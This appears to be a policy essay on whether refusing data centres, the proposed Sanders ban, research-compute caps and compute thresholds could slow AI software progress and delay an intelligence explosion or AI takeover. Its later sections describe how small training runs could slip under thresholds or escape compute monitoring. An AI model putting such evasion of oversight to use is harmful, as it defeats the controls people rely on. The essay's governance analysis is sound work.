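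Most Americans already held that opinion in February, before the summer's hacking incidents and export controls, when Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63%. A YouGov (2026) poll from around the end of May found majority support for that view among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that Sanders told the Senate after the midterms that the local votes on data centres sent "an unmistakable message" to Congress about AI. This goes too far in treating those votes as evidence of opinion about AI. Even a voter who thinks AI is moving too fast may oppose a data centre because of her well water.

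Exit polls don't settle the question either. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found large majorities of voters against data centres in their own community, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority told exit pollsters data centres were a top issue. Neither result shows why voters felt this way. A better test would be to ask people whether they would accept the same building, with the same power and water use, if it stored films instead of training AI.

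There is some evidence that local costs don't fully explain opposition to data centres. Gradient Flow, an AI newsletter, says about 70% of people oppose data centres, including people with no project nearby. It suspects that this opposition reflects a larger question of whether people want AI to develop this quickly and on these terms. Lundry notes that about 80% of voters in Wilmington, Ohio, chose to overturn four rezonings even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. They may simply have wanted to keep the next developer out.

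A town's reasons for rejecting a data centre hardly affect the speed of software progress at first, because a rejected data centre can't train anything. But the reasons matter for consent, because a town that votes on noise has not decided anything about AI.

Motives also affect how long a refusal lasts. If people mainly object to bills, a rich enough company can pay those bills. Gradient Flow reports that Microsoft was expected to pay about $19.6 million in property taxes in 2026 in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, a village of around 28,000 people, or about $700 per resident. During a takeoff, AI companies could probably afford far more. But Gradient Flow also warns that larger offers can backfire, because residents may think the company is buying their consent.

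### Six training cycles after a refusal

A town can refuse a new data centre but can't easily do anything about those already running. North Carolina had at least 93 when Charlotte adopted its pause, according to Thomae, and more than 20 new projects had been announced since the start of 2025. Google's site in Lenoir, North Carolina, dates from 2007, and in 2026 the company announced a $1 billion expansion there.

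Refusing a data centre therefore affects software only after a delay. In the earlier hypothetical example, a company needs 12 months to get a permit and 18 months to build. If the town refuses the permit at month 12, the company loses no computing power until month 30, when the site would have opened. Those 18 months are long enough for six training cycles of three months each.

| What the public stops | Time until the site would have opened | Three-month training cycles | If AI cuts a cycle to one month |
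|---|---|---|---|
| A project nobody has applied for yet | 30 months | 10 | 30 |
| A project refused after a year's review | 18 months | 6 | 18 |
| A building three months from completion | 3 months | 1 | 3 |

Local votes mostly fall in the first two rows. The Sanders bill would also fall in the third because it would halt work already under way, so the first chips it kept offline would be those due to start running the next month.

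The reply to the objection about existing computers is that they soon become a small share of the computing power a company expects to have. If its computing power would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, like recent chip sales, then after one year without growth it has 40% of what it planned. We can estimate the effect on software by holding labour fixed and using Greenblatt's formula, which gives compute an exponent of 0.45. We also assume that next year's chips do 1.4 times as much work for the same electricity.

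| Policy after one year | Research compute, relative to no restriction | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| One planned site in ten refused, equal to 10% of compute | 90% | About 95% |
| No new sites, but better chips in old ones | 56% | About 77% |
| No new sites and no new chips | 40% | About 66% |

A ban on new sites alone would still let companies replace old chips at existing ones, so it matters that the Sanders bill covers upgrading as well as building. The bill doesn't define upgrading, but it counts server racks as part of a data centre, so new racks of chips would probably qualify.

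The figures are rough. They leave out the research labour that would be lost along with the chips, since AI researchers run on chips too. They also leave out the chips a company could take back from its customers, which would reduce the loss.

Governments could also restrict how companies use the computers they already have. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that companies then move computing power away from research on making AI more capable. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power on such research and 19% on serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is probably too little to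 prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to put stronger rules in place.

By Greenblatt's formula, cutting research's share of computing from 64% to 15% would almost immediately slow software progress to about 52% of its former speed. Stopping all new buildings and chips would slow it less, even after a year. But a cap on research computing needs auditors inside the company and a government or an agreement between companies to enforce it, which planning boards cannot provide.

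### Where a refused project goes

Developers can often move a refused project elsewhere, and Gradient Flow lists Texas, Tennessee, the Dakotas and other countries as possible destinations. It adds that companies may prefer places with weaker environmental rules or less political accountability, so an effort to increase public control could end up reducing it.

In the earlier example, a company that tries a second town only after the first refuses still loses a year, or four training cycles. But large developers usually look at many sites at once, so a single refusal will often cause almost no delay.

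Refusals affect the total only when companies run out of good sites. Companies need land near very large supplies of electricity, so a few hundred hostile towns in regions with such land could matter more than thousands elsewhere. The midterms may have brought that point closer. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all data centre hot spots, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Texas is on Gradient Flow's list of places to escape to.

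A governor can't cancel every project, and once in office may be swayed by the tax revenue. Courts can also weaken a refusal. Gradient Flow describes a small township that voted 4 to 1 against rezoning land for a data centre, then settled when the developer sued because it could not afford to keep fighting.

American export licences for chips make moving abroad harder, as OpenAI's Abu Dhabi project showed. The Sanders bill would turn those controls into a general ban on exports to any country without similar AI laws. The United States is in a strong position to do this because so many leading chips are American designs. China would keep building with its own chips, so a national halt would slow American software progress more than global progress.

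### Smaller training runs and weaker thresholds

The usual way to turn control over hardware into rules about software is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal rule applies. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. A threshold spares small developers and gives officials a number they can, in principle, check before anyone has tested the model.

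It also goes out of date as algorithms improve. In a 2023 paper, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described how these improvements let more developers reach a given level of ability, while the leaders use them to go further. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after.

Anthropic has already reached this point. As Kaplan reported, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's argument that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish thinks the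 lower threshold would affect his company more than most because it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

If software efficiency triples each year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of progress. If AI sped up software progress threefold, so that efficiency grew 27-fold a year, it would offset about eight months.

Smaller training runs are also easier to hide or to fit into a site below the 25-megawatt limit in many of the November bans. Under the assumptions used earlier for Colossus 2, a 25-megawatt site full of H100 chips could complete 10^26 operations in about six and a half months and 10^25 in less than three weeks. Newer chips would be faster. A company would still need far more computing for its experiments, but it could do the final training run at a site that voters had not been asked about.

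On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. One proposal, Plan A, would have made algorithmic discoveries public, on the theory that inspectors could watch every cluster of chips large enough to use them. If a much smaller cluster is enough, someone could train a dangerous model undetected. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

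Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need. If Anthropic's larger Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, as he guesses, and methods discovered since are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26, and matching its successor would take more. Weaker models may have fallen below the threshold while the ones that matter most for takeoff remain above it.

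Regulators could also stop relying on operations alone. McCandlish wants rules to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, so a better algorithm would not get around this limit as it does a limit on operations. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not cover the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code. The limit would also depend on figures that the companies hold.

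The erosion of compute thresholds weakens the laws that rely on them more than it weakens control over data centre construction. A threshold applies to a single training run, while a company that cannot build data centres has less computing power for everything it does, including experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck in software progress, chips still matter when final training runs become small.

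### When refusing buildings would slow software

The answer depends on how much software can improve on a fixed set of chips, which the best estimates don't settle. If the software feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, a broad refusal to build data centres would slow AI research substantially within a year or two. If the loop is strong enough, the refusal would make it start from a slower pace but couldn't stop it.

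Refusing data centres therefore gives the public the least control over AI software if the takeoff argument's third premise is right and software can improve a long way without new chips, which is also when the public most needs that control. In that case, a halt would do more if it came early, while the loop still needed new chips, but few voters would be alarmed enough at that stage to want one.

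Refusing a data centre also blocks every use of it. The same building might run a hospital's AI assistant in the morning and a company's automated researchers at night, and a town that rejects it can't block only the researchers or ask the company to build a safer model.

The threat of refusal could be more useful than refusal, because it works without the six-cycle delay. A company that wants a gigawatt in 2029 needs permission now, so a legislature could attach conditions now. It might approve large new sites only for companies that accept government evaluators, disclose how they use their computing power, or get approval before training their most capable models at any of their sites. Zoning law mostly concerns what a building does to its neighbours, so a town that tried this alone would probably lose in court. A state or national legislature would have a better chance, and its members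 would have to vote on AI itself. But companies would have a reason to agree only while they needed more buildings.
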